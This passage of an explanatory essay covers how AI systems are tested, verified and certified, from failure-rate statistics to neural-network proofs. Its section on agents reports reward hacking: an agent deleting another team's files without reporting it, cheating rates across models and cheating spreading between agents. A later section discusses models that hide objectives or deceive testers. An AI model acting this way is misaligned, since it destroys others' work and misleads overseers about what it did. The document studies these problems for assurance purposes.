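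### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs and a tester picks inputs at random. One test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs so many tests without a failure that a model failing at rate p would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

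(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. If one test fails, the first number rises to about 4,700.

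The lender might define a failure as an approval that turns into a refusal when the applicant's income rises by ten euros and nothing else changes. A program can check 3,000 past applications for this failure in seconds. If it finds none, the lender can claim that the failure affects fewer than one application in a thousand, without knowing how the network's weights produce its decisions.

The 95% figure describes the test and is easy to misuse. If a developer tries 20 versions of a network, each with a failure rate of one in a thousand, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes all 3,000 tests by luck. An inspector who sees only the successful result cannot detect this, so the developer should have to keep a record of every version it tested.

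A low overall failure rate can also hide a high rate in a small group. If recent immigrants make up 1% of applicants, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them, and 30 tests without a failure show only that the group's failure rate is below 9.5%. To show that the group's rate is below one in a thousand, the lender needs 3,000 applications from recent immigrants, which it may not have.

### Miles without a death

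*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies this calculation to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as a test, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for the injury rate.

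No real fleet will avoid deaths altogether, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars must drive to measure their death rate to within 20%. With x deaths, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. Setting this equal to 0.2 gives 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would need even longer to reach the same precision, because they would have to drive more miles before 96 deaths occurred.

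A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, asked why anyone would test only a hundred cars, when 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. They would, but a test with 100,000 cars on public roads is already a deployment. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's related estimate, that it would take 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement on human drivers, relies on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. But a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have about 44 deaths over 5 billion miles, and Kalra and Paddock use the approximation only when there are more than 30, so the objection matters more for smaller samples.

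Results from driverless fleets since then fit this arithmetic. By September 2025 Waymo, the largest American operator, had reported 127 million miles without a human driver. At the human rate, that distance would produce an average of 1.4 deaths, with a one-in-four chance of none, so a count of deaths could show very little. It would also produce about 98 injuries, enough for a comparison. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work with Waymo's data, compared its first 56.7 million miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. This is good evidence that the cars hurt fewer people on the roads where they drive, but weaker evidence about deaths and little evidence about safety in snow or on mountain roads.

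These calculations assume that the tests resemble later use, that the system gives the same output for the same input, and that nobody changes the model afterwards. All three assumptions often fail for learned models.

### Equal on the test, different in use

Developers usually test a network on cases held back from its training data. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that networks with nearly equal scores on such a test can differ much more on other kinds of images. They trained 50 image networks of the same design on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test photographs, all 50 were right about 76% of the time, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated copies of the photographs, average accuracy fell to about 20%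 and the standard deviation rose to about 2.4 points. Networks that grade diabetic eye disease also scored alike on images from familiar cameras but diverged on images from a type of camera absent from their training.

D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification. Many models can fit the training data and pass the usual test equally well, and which one the developer gets depends on chance. This is model multiplicity with an additional danger, because the models may differ most in conditions nobody has tested. Suppose one version of the lender's network relies mainly on savings and another on years in the present job. Both may predict default equally well while the economy is growing. In a recession, when even the longest-serving staff lose their jobs as firms close, the second version will do worse, and tests on records from the good years could not have revealed the difference.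 The 270 bracket-classifying networks described earlier are a later example, since they agreed on familiar strings but followed different rules on new ones.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) is more encouraging. It compared many models on several kinds of data and found that accuracy on familiar data often predicted accuracy on new data closely, though there were exceptions, such as tissue slides from other hospitals. This is compatible with the finding of D'Amour and colleagues, who compared models that were equally good on the usual test, whereas Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality. A lender that replaces a poor network with a much better one can expect an improvement in new conditions too, but the usual test can't help it choose between two networks with the same score.

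It can instead test the conditions it is worried about. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and stress that evidence of robustness against one kind of change does not establish robustness against another. A claim that an auditor can assess therefore has to specify the system, the required behaviour and its pass mark, and the condition under which the system must meet it. For example, an image classifier might have to keep a stated accuracy on pictures with a stated amount of noise. The lender could claim that its network still ranks applicants to a stated accuracy when unemployment exceeds 10%, and test this on loans from the last severe recession if it kept the records. That test would not show how the network would perform in a recession whose causes were unlike any in the records. Owotogbe and colleagues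 also surveyed 128 practitioners, who strongly supported 41 of the 43 audit requirements drawn from the literature, but nobody has yet tried the full set in a real audit.

### The same prompt, another answer

Users can turn off a language model's random choice of words by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next word or part of a word. Even then, the same prompt often gives different answers, although in theory it should give the same one every time.

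Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the differences between a model's outputs on the same input to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a machine keeps only three significant digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 becomes 1,250, and the remaining 3.4 is lost. With ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

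A language model's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches. Many engineers instead attribute the variation in answers to the thousands of processor cores that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation because the operations that a language model normally uses to produce text add their numbers in a fixed order and give identical results when the whole workload is identical.

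Most of these differences are far too small to matter. The lender's network would reverse a decision only for an applicant whose estimate is almost exactly 8%. But in a language model, a tiny difference can swap the two most likely words, and every later word depends on the one chosen. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All the answers were the same for the first 102 words and word-parts. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". In total, the model gave 80 different answers. *The Unseen Variable* recounts that all 1,000 became identical with new software that adds the numbers in the same order for every batch size.

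The remedy slows computation. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, the fixed order increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds, or by 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for a later version. That version can also make random draws repeatable by fixing the random numbers for each request. Different hardware or a software update may still change the result.

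A system whose outputs vary for the same input can still have a stable failure rate, so the 3/p calculation still holds if the tester samples that variation along with the inputs. This requires testing at busy hours as well as quiet ones. But one test of a particular case does not show how the system will handle that case again. If a language model misreads a certain loan file 8 times in 1,000, a single test of that file will miss the problem 99.2% of the time. An inspector who reruns a disputed refusal a year later may get an approval, even if the records of both runs are accurate. For high-stakes decisions, reproducibility seems worth a slowdown of a third.

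### Approving changes before they happen

A test result strictly applies only to the version tested. Waymo's figures, for example, combine miles driven by successive versions of its software. If a developer had to repeat its 3,000 tests with new data after every update, it might leave known faults uncorrected.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more practical arrangement for medical devices. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. According to the FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled devices, issued in December 2024, the plan has three parts: a description of the intended modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of an eye-disease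 detector might plan to retrain it on images from new cameras and release the new version only if it finds at least as many cases as the old one on a separate set of images. A change outside the plan, such as using the device to detect a different disease, would need a new review.

The FDA thus approves a testing procedure as well as a model, which is sensible if the procedure remains demanding after repeated use. A manufacturer that tries version after version on the same images will eventually find one that passes partly by luck, as with the 20 networks. The plan therefore has to set how often developers can use the test data and when they must collect more.

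The FDA does not generally require a device to explain itself. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image, after a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The device correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it. Authorising a device on its test results, without requiring an explanation, is close to the policy that London recommends for medical AI. But many AI devices reach the market on less evidence, because the most common route requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which often does not take a new clinical trial.

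Explanations matter more in deciding whether the FDA reviews software at all. Under a 2016 law, software that supports a clinician's decision can fall outside the definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis of its recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on that recommendation. Software that analyses medical images cannot use this exemption. The FDA's revised guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), keeps the independent-review condition but relaxes another restriction. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements just because software gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

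So a developer can either let clinicians check the reasoning or submit evidence that the device works. That choice is reasonable for a dosing rule that a doctor can follow on paper. It is less reasonable for a neural network, because the guidance calls for a plain-language account of the algorithm's logic, data and validation, and a doctor could read all of that and still not know why the software recommended a particular drug for a particular patient.

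### Twenty agents on one test

AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, are harder to test than a credit model because they can complete a task in ways the tester did not foresee. One of these is cheating, also called reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

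| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and the rates of two Google models differ by a factor of eight. A buyer therefore cannot infer an agent's behaviour from its general ability or its maker. A test that reveals such large differences is useful even though nobody can explain them.

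The exact figures are less certain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times, but repeating a scenario provides little information about other scenarios. Even a model that never cheated in 25 independent scenarios could, at 95% confidence, cheat in up to 11% of scenarios of that kind. That calculation also assumes the scenarios are a random sample of the work agents do, but researchers wrote them. Google's newest models were among the strongest on another Gray Swan test, which measures resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads.

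The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every model it tested for cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates over 475 runs of AISI's cybersecurity tests, including 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are not directly comparable with Gray Swan's because both the models and the tasks differ. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also notes that an agent that cheats on a test of ability may appear to have a skill it lacks.

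Measuring cheating also depends on recognising it. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) notes that most measurements rely on people or language models to judge the runs, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead builds shortcuts into the tasks, and a program can detect when an agent takes one. This gives a reliable count for those shortcuts, but not for any others the agent may find.

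Testing agents alone when they will work in groups is a clearer case of a test that doesn't resemble use. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's work, 34% cheated. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. A company could therefore measure one agent's failure rate accurately over 3,000 tests and still badly misjudge how often a team of those agents would fail.

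### Claims about what a model does not have

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests cannot verify some claims, however many tests are run. They accept that such tests are often adequate for bias, for stated kinds of robustness and for showing that a model has some ability. They object to relying on tests for claims of absence, such as that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. A model that conceals an objective throughout the tests produces the same results as a model that never had one. This could happen in practice, because language models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. The 3/p calculation then fails because the tests no longer resemble later use, and increasing n does not help.

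For 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, the paper compares the model access that their claims seem to presuppose with the access that outside evaluators usually get. It examines seven of them in detail and finds a mismatch for at least one claim in each. Seth and Sankarapu call this mismatch the "audit gap". This comparison is less secure than the paper's logical argument, because they checked only four of the 21 texts against the original wording and acknowledge that their ratings partly reflect a judgement about what access evaluators should have. Some legal duties also require less than they appear to. For example, a bank can meet Article 15 of the AI Act with tests and monitoring.

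One objection Seth and Sankarapu answer is that aviation and medicine already manage with probabilities derived from tests. They reply that engineers know fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics or chemistry limits their operating conditions, while advanced AI has no comparable limits. The reply is fair for a general-purpose agent, but it does not apply to a network that only estimates the risk of default from 20 numbers.

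Another objection is that developers can limit the harm a model could do, whatever its objectives, for example by requiring a person to approve certain actions. Seth and Sankarapu consider such safeguards a complement to their proposal, because they limit the risk only while they hold and don't establish anything about the model. That is correct, though a regulator concerned with harm may reasonably care more about the safeguards.

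As a remedy, they propose supplementing tests with evidence from inside the network. They cite a study in which simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Such a detector could reveal deception that the text conceals, but it cannot prove that deception is absent either, since it misses 1–5% of deceptive answers. If only one answer in a thousand is deceptive, more than nine in ten of its flags will be false alarms. Training it also requires examples of deception, and a new kind might look different inside the network.

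Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to be that internal evidence may be as fragile as behavioural evidence and merely look more scientific. Mahale's finding that defensible analyses of one small model usually produced different statements supports this objection. Seth and Sankarapu respond by asking for three kinds of internal evidence that must agree, in voluntary trials where someone other than the developer sets the pass marks in advance. They would change their minds substantially if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without internal evidence, or if the trials showed that internal evidence was no better than well-designed behavioural tests. They say regulators should narrow the claims they ask developers to support if the trials do not give reproducible results.

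Regulators could narrow many of those claims now. For example, they could replace "the agent has no hidden objectives", for which there is no test, with "the agent deletes other teams' files in fewer than one in a thousand clean-up tasks". That claim can be tested before deployment, and the agent's owner can keep checking it afterward by counting deletions in real tasks.

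## What can be proved about a network

Formal verification can prove that some kinds of failure never happen, whereas three thousand successful tests show only that a failure is probably rare. A verifier is a program that takes the network's weights, a set S of inputs and a property that the output must have, and searches S for an input whose output breaks the property. It may find such an input, called a counterexample, prove that S contains none, or run out of time without an answer.

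The lender wanted to be sure that no applicant whose debts exceed three years' income receives a default estimate below 5%. Here S contains every combination of inputs, within realistic limits, that meets this debt condition, and the property is f(x) ≥ 0.05. The verifier needs the weights, but nobody has to understand them.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, which can each take any value between 0 and 1:

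y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

The units in the lender's network use ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose someone wants a proof that y never exceeds 1.5.

The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value at each step. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. For y to reach 2, both units would have to output 1 at once, but the first does so only when a = 1 and b = 0, and the second only when a = 0 and b = 1. The true maximum is 1, because y is the distance between a and b.

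The verifier can find that maximum by splitting the problem into cases according to whether each unit is on (passing its input through) or off (returning zero).

| ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(b − a) | When this happens | y | Highest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | a ≥ b | a − b | 1 |
| Off | On | b ≥ a | b − a | 1 |
| On | On | a = b | 0 | 0 |
| Off | Off | a = b | 0 | 0 |

Within each case, y is a linear formula, so standard methods can find its maximum exactly. But each extra unit doubles the number of cases. Two units give four, and the lender's 200 units give 2²⁰⁰, a number with 61 digits.

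Verifiers use shortcuts to avoid most of these cases. Once the program assumes that a ≥ b, for example, it knows that b − a cannot be positive, so the second unit needs no split of its own. Another shortcut replaces each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

This gives the exact answer without splitting, because a and b cancel. In larger networks the lines usually give a loose bound, and the program splits units until the bound is tight enough.

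### Why some proofs take so long

No known method quickly checks such properties for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues argued in *Reluplex* (2017) that the task is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, can be very slow to find. A fast method for solving any one of these problems could be used to solve all the others quickly.

The easy half of the argument is that anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. For the hard half, Katz and colleagues showed how to turn a logic puzzle into a network. Suppose p, q and r are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and the puzzle requires at least one of them to be true. The formula

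1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

gives 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A puzzle with n such conditions becomes a network that adds up n of these formulas, and the puzzle has a solution only if the total can reach n. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every puzzle of this kind.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) identifies and repairs flaws in the original proof. It also shows that the problem remains just as hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, so a regulator could not make verification easy by requiring shallow networks.

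These results concern the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to verify than one built to encode a puzzle. But they do suggest that a proof is harder to inspect than a counterexample. An inspector can check a counterexample by running the network once, whereas a proof that none exists may consist of millions of cases, so the inspector has to check it with another program or trust the verifier.

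### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its advice came from a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 weights, roughly as many as the lender's network. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: do nothing, or make a weak or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

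Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations could not rule out a fault between the tested points. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties as formulas and checked each on between one and 45 of the networks. The table lists seven of the properties.

| Situation | Required advice | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower | Score for "do nothing" stays below a limit (low is good) | Proved for 41 networks; 4 timed out | 110 hours |
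| Same, in similar conditions | "Do nothing" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Other aircraft directly ahead (two versions) | Never "do nothing" | Proved for 42 networks in each version | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | – |
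| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Do nothing" or "weak left" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

The last counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. The 35 failures occurred because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers later decided that this behavior was acceptable, so the fault was in the formula and not the networks.

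All these proofs concern only the advice. Whether an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid a collision also depends on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work that identified regions where the table's advice could not lead to a collision.

The proofs also explain very little. Proving the first property took about 1.5 million splits, and an engineer who read through them would learn that the property holds but almost nothing about why.

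### Results from the 2026 contest

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, including the property that had timed out in 2017. Some of the gain comes from faster hardware, since all three ran on graphics processors.

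The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the contest, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines straight-line bounds with splitting, like the methods used on the small network above. The table shows its results on some of the problem sets.

| Task | Weights per network | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
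| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Photographs, VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Photographs, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. VGGNet-16 was the largest network in the contest, but some of its 18 problems let only a few of the picture's 150,528 numbers vary, so a proof would cover only a small part of the network's behaviour. No program in the contest proved any property of the much smaller traffic-sign networks. Some of the teams that proposed problems also removed the easiest ones first, as with CIFAR-100, so the shares of problems solved are not success rates for networks in general.

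The lender's network is small enough that a proof of its 5% bound looks feasible, although it has 20 inputs compared with five for ACAS Xu. Proving that a ten-euro rise in income never turns an approval into a refusal is harder, because the verifier has to compare two runs of the network, which doubles the number of units. In 2017 Katz and colleagues could prove properties of this kind only for small networks. The contest's new file format can express such properties.

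Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One set of networks in the contest classifies small photographs into ten categories. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 in every colour value classified 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and the verifier could prove that no such change would alter the correct answer for 66.0% of them. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

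A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. The organisers penalised one answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, because they were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no such errors, although Anthropic's Claude Code had written it in two months under the direction of two researchers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every verifier to produce a proof that another program can check, so that an inspector would not have to trust the verifier.

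Rounding is a further weakness. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The 2026 contest therefore checked every counterexample with one fixed version of the software. Rounding hardly matters to a bank, because a default estimate of 4.9999% is as good as 5%. If a manufacturer knows how large the rounding errors can be, it can allow for them by proving a slightly stricter property than it needs.

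### What a formula cannot describe

A verifier can prove only what someone has written as a formula. "Never turn faster than 3 degrees per second" is easy to write because the network outputs the turn rate as a number. To write "recognise every pedestrian" as a formula, someone would have to define, in terms of pixels, exactly the set of all possible pictures of a pedestrian, which nobody can do. Such a definition could itself be used to recognise pedestrians, so there would be little need for the network.

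Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take one picture x that the network classifies correctly and check that

label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ whose pixels each differ from x by at most ε

If ε is 2 steps out of 255, a person would see no difference between the pictures. The proof covers an enormous number of them, but they all show the same pedestrian in the same place. It does not cover pictures of her after she has taken a step, or of another pedestrian in a raincoat. If the network had missed her in the original picture, the same kind of proof would show only that it misses her in all the others too.

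Some problems in the contest use more natural changes, such as small camera movements in an indoor scene. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties in the camera group, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another group uses a second network to generate distorted versions of handwritten digits. This allows larger and more realistic changes, but the proof covers only the distortions that the second network can produce.

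The same difficulty arises with language. One task in the contest concerns a filter that should recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. To define S, the researchers reworded a question in many ways and took the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. A new wording may fall outside the box, and the proof would then not cover it. The box also contains lists that may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be harmless. The task also covers medical questions and has 1,080 boxes in total. α,β-CROWN proved the required property for 418 of them and found counterexamples in the other 662.

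### Simple limits around a network

An engineer can often guarantee a limit without verifying the network at all, by passing its output through a few lines of ordinary code. If a network proposes a turn rate u, the code sends the aircraft's controls

min(3, max(−3, u))

and the command can never exceed 3 degrees per second in either direction. The lender can do the same by raising any estimate below 5% to 5% when debts exceed three years' income. Both guarantees take one line to prove. They also survive retraining, whereas a proof about the weights lapses as soon as the weights change.

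For the pedestrian, the limit can work without recognition. A car at 50 km/h that reacts within half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 23 metres. A simple rule can apply the brakes whenever radar detects an object within that distance ahead, however the network classifies it. But the rule depends on the radar and may brake for a plastic bag. It also does nothing about a child about to run out from between parked cars, so the network still has to handle situations like this that no formula describes.

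Limits of this kind also need a safe action to fall back on. A lender can send a doubtful application to its staff and a car can usually stop, but an aeroplane cannot stop in the air. Limiting each command separately may not be enough, because a series of permitted turns can lead to a position from which no permitted turn avoids a collision. Engineers therefore look for a set of safe states that the system never leaves once it is inside. In one group of contest problems, a small network defines this set. The verifier has to prove that every state in the set meets the safety rules and that the next state is always in the set too. Six of the 12 networks passed and six failed. The guarantee for those that passed holds only if the equations for the system's motion are right.

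### Aviation rules

Aircraft software is hard to certify when part of it is learned. Engineers normally trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, but no line of code in an ACAS Xu network corresponds to "turn right if an aircraft approaches from the left". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with the idea of learning assurance, which means gathering evidence about the data and training process as well as the finished network.

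In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists what this evidence includes. The developer must define the requirements and the system's operating conditions, show that the data represent those conditions, test the model's robustness, control its versions and monitor it in service. All of this must feed into the aircraft's safety assessment. The paper does not call for a formal proof. EASA also adjusts the effort to the risk and to how far people rely on the system. An AI tool used by an approved organisation may need no separate qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The same reasoning supports simple limits around a network.

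On explainability, EASA asks for the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand the system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs. It also asks that the level of explanation suit the situation. Like OSFI's "appropriately explainable", that standard is not specific enough for an inspector to measure.

Most of this is not yet binding. In November 2025 EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI that would carry the AI Act's high-risk requirements into aviation. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal was due in 2026 to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. That proposal was not among the recent publications EASA listed in September. EASA's 2024 technical guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight.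 A June 2026 draft, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026), adds advanced automation, where the human may be absent, and techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

Manufacturers are also waiting for an industry standard. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main document, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025 the committee planned to publish it in June 2026, according to its presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Documents on use cases and reinforcement learning should follow in June 2027.

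The same page describes AI systems as "fundamentally non-deterministic", although a network with fixed weights, like those in ACAS Xu, is in principle repeatable. Engineers still can't foresee how it will behave across all inputs, and proofs can supply part of that knowledge. For this reason Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, contributed the contest problems on estimating the remaining life of parts. Some of them require the estimate to move in the right direction when sensor readings shift. An engineer can state that rule without knowing the correct estimate. Seven verifiers settled all 62 problems.

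### Shorter proofs from a better explanation

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN do not use any explanation of how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) asked whether such an explanation could make a proof shorter. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of several numbers, then tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each transformer.

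Four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this is the longest proof and requires no understanding of the network. A researcher who has studied the circuits may know that the network attends mostly to the largest number and then copies that number to the output. A proof can check these two steps separately, and the first requires comparing the attention received by only 4,096 pairs of numbers. The proof then combines the worst results from both steps and counts only the inputs for which the answer must still be right.

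*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A program takes the weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. If the explanation is poor, the minimum is still valid but may be low, perhaps zero. The researcher wants a short proof and a minimum close to the true accuracy, but these aims conflict. A shorter proof ignores more detail, so it has to allow for more possible errors. If a network is right 99% of the time, one proof might guarantee 95%, and another a tenth as long might guarantee only 60%.

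Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding improves this trade-off. Using more of what they knew about the mechanism let them write shorter proofs, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The bound can therefore be used to grade an explanation. This could help when defensible analyses of one model lead to different circuits, as Mahale found. Two analysts could turn their circuits into proofs of the same length and compare the accuracy each proof guarantees. A better grade would not prove that a circuit was the only correct one, but an analyst could not easily inflate the grade by choosing a convenient test or a vague description.

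The main obstacle is the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Describing the pattern in a set of weights leaves small irregular remainders, and the proof has to assume that they all push towards the wrong answer. If there are 100 of them and each can shift a score by up to 0.01, the proof must allow for a total shift of 1. But if their directions are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical shift is no more than about 0.1. The interval bound of 2 for the small network above was similarly too high because it assumed that both units could reach their maximum together. In a network with several steps, the allowance made at one step enlarges the allowance needed at the next, until the proof guarantees almost nothing.

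Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might assume typical remainders instead of the worst ones. This would give much better figures for large networks, but the result would be an estimate rather than a proof. An inspector would have to know when the assumption fails, as it is likely to for an input designed to mislead the network.

So far the method has worked only on very small models. The transformers in the 2024 study had one layer and lacked some standard parts of a language model, and the researchers could not shorten the proof of the copying step by much. Their proofs also gave no important new insight into the networks. Later work by Wu and colleagues gave more insight. They applied the method to small networks that had learned the multiplication tables of mathematical groups. Other researchers had already published explanations of such networks, but those explanations alone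 did not yield a useful bound. Wu and colleagues had to find further structure in the networks before they could prove that many of them were accurate.

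## What an inspector can check, and with what access

An inspector has to establish whether the deployed model is the one that was assessed, what it did in a disputed case, and whether the maker's general claims about it are true. The first check matters because a bank, for example, may have replaced its network since the assessment, and a proof about the old network would not cover the new one. The maker usually holds most of the evidence, so what the inspector can check depends on the access that the maker grants or the law provides.

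### Is this the model that somebody assessed?

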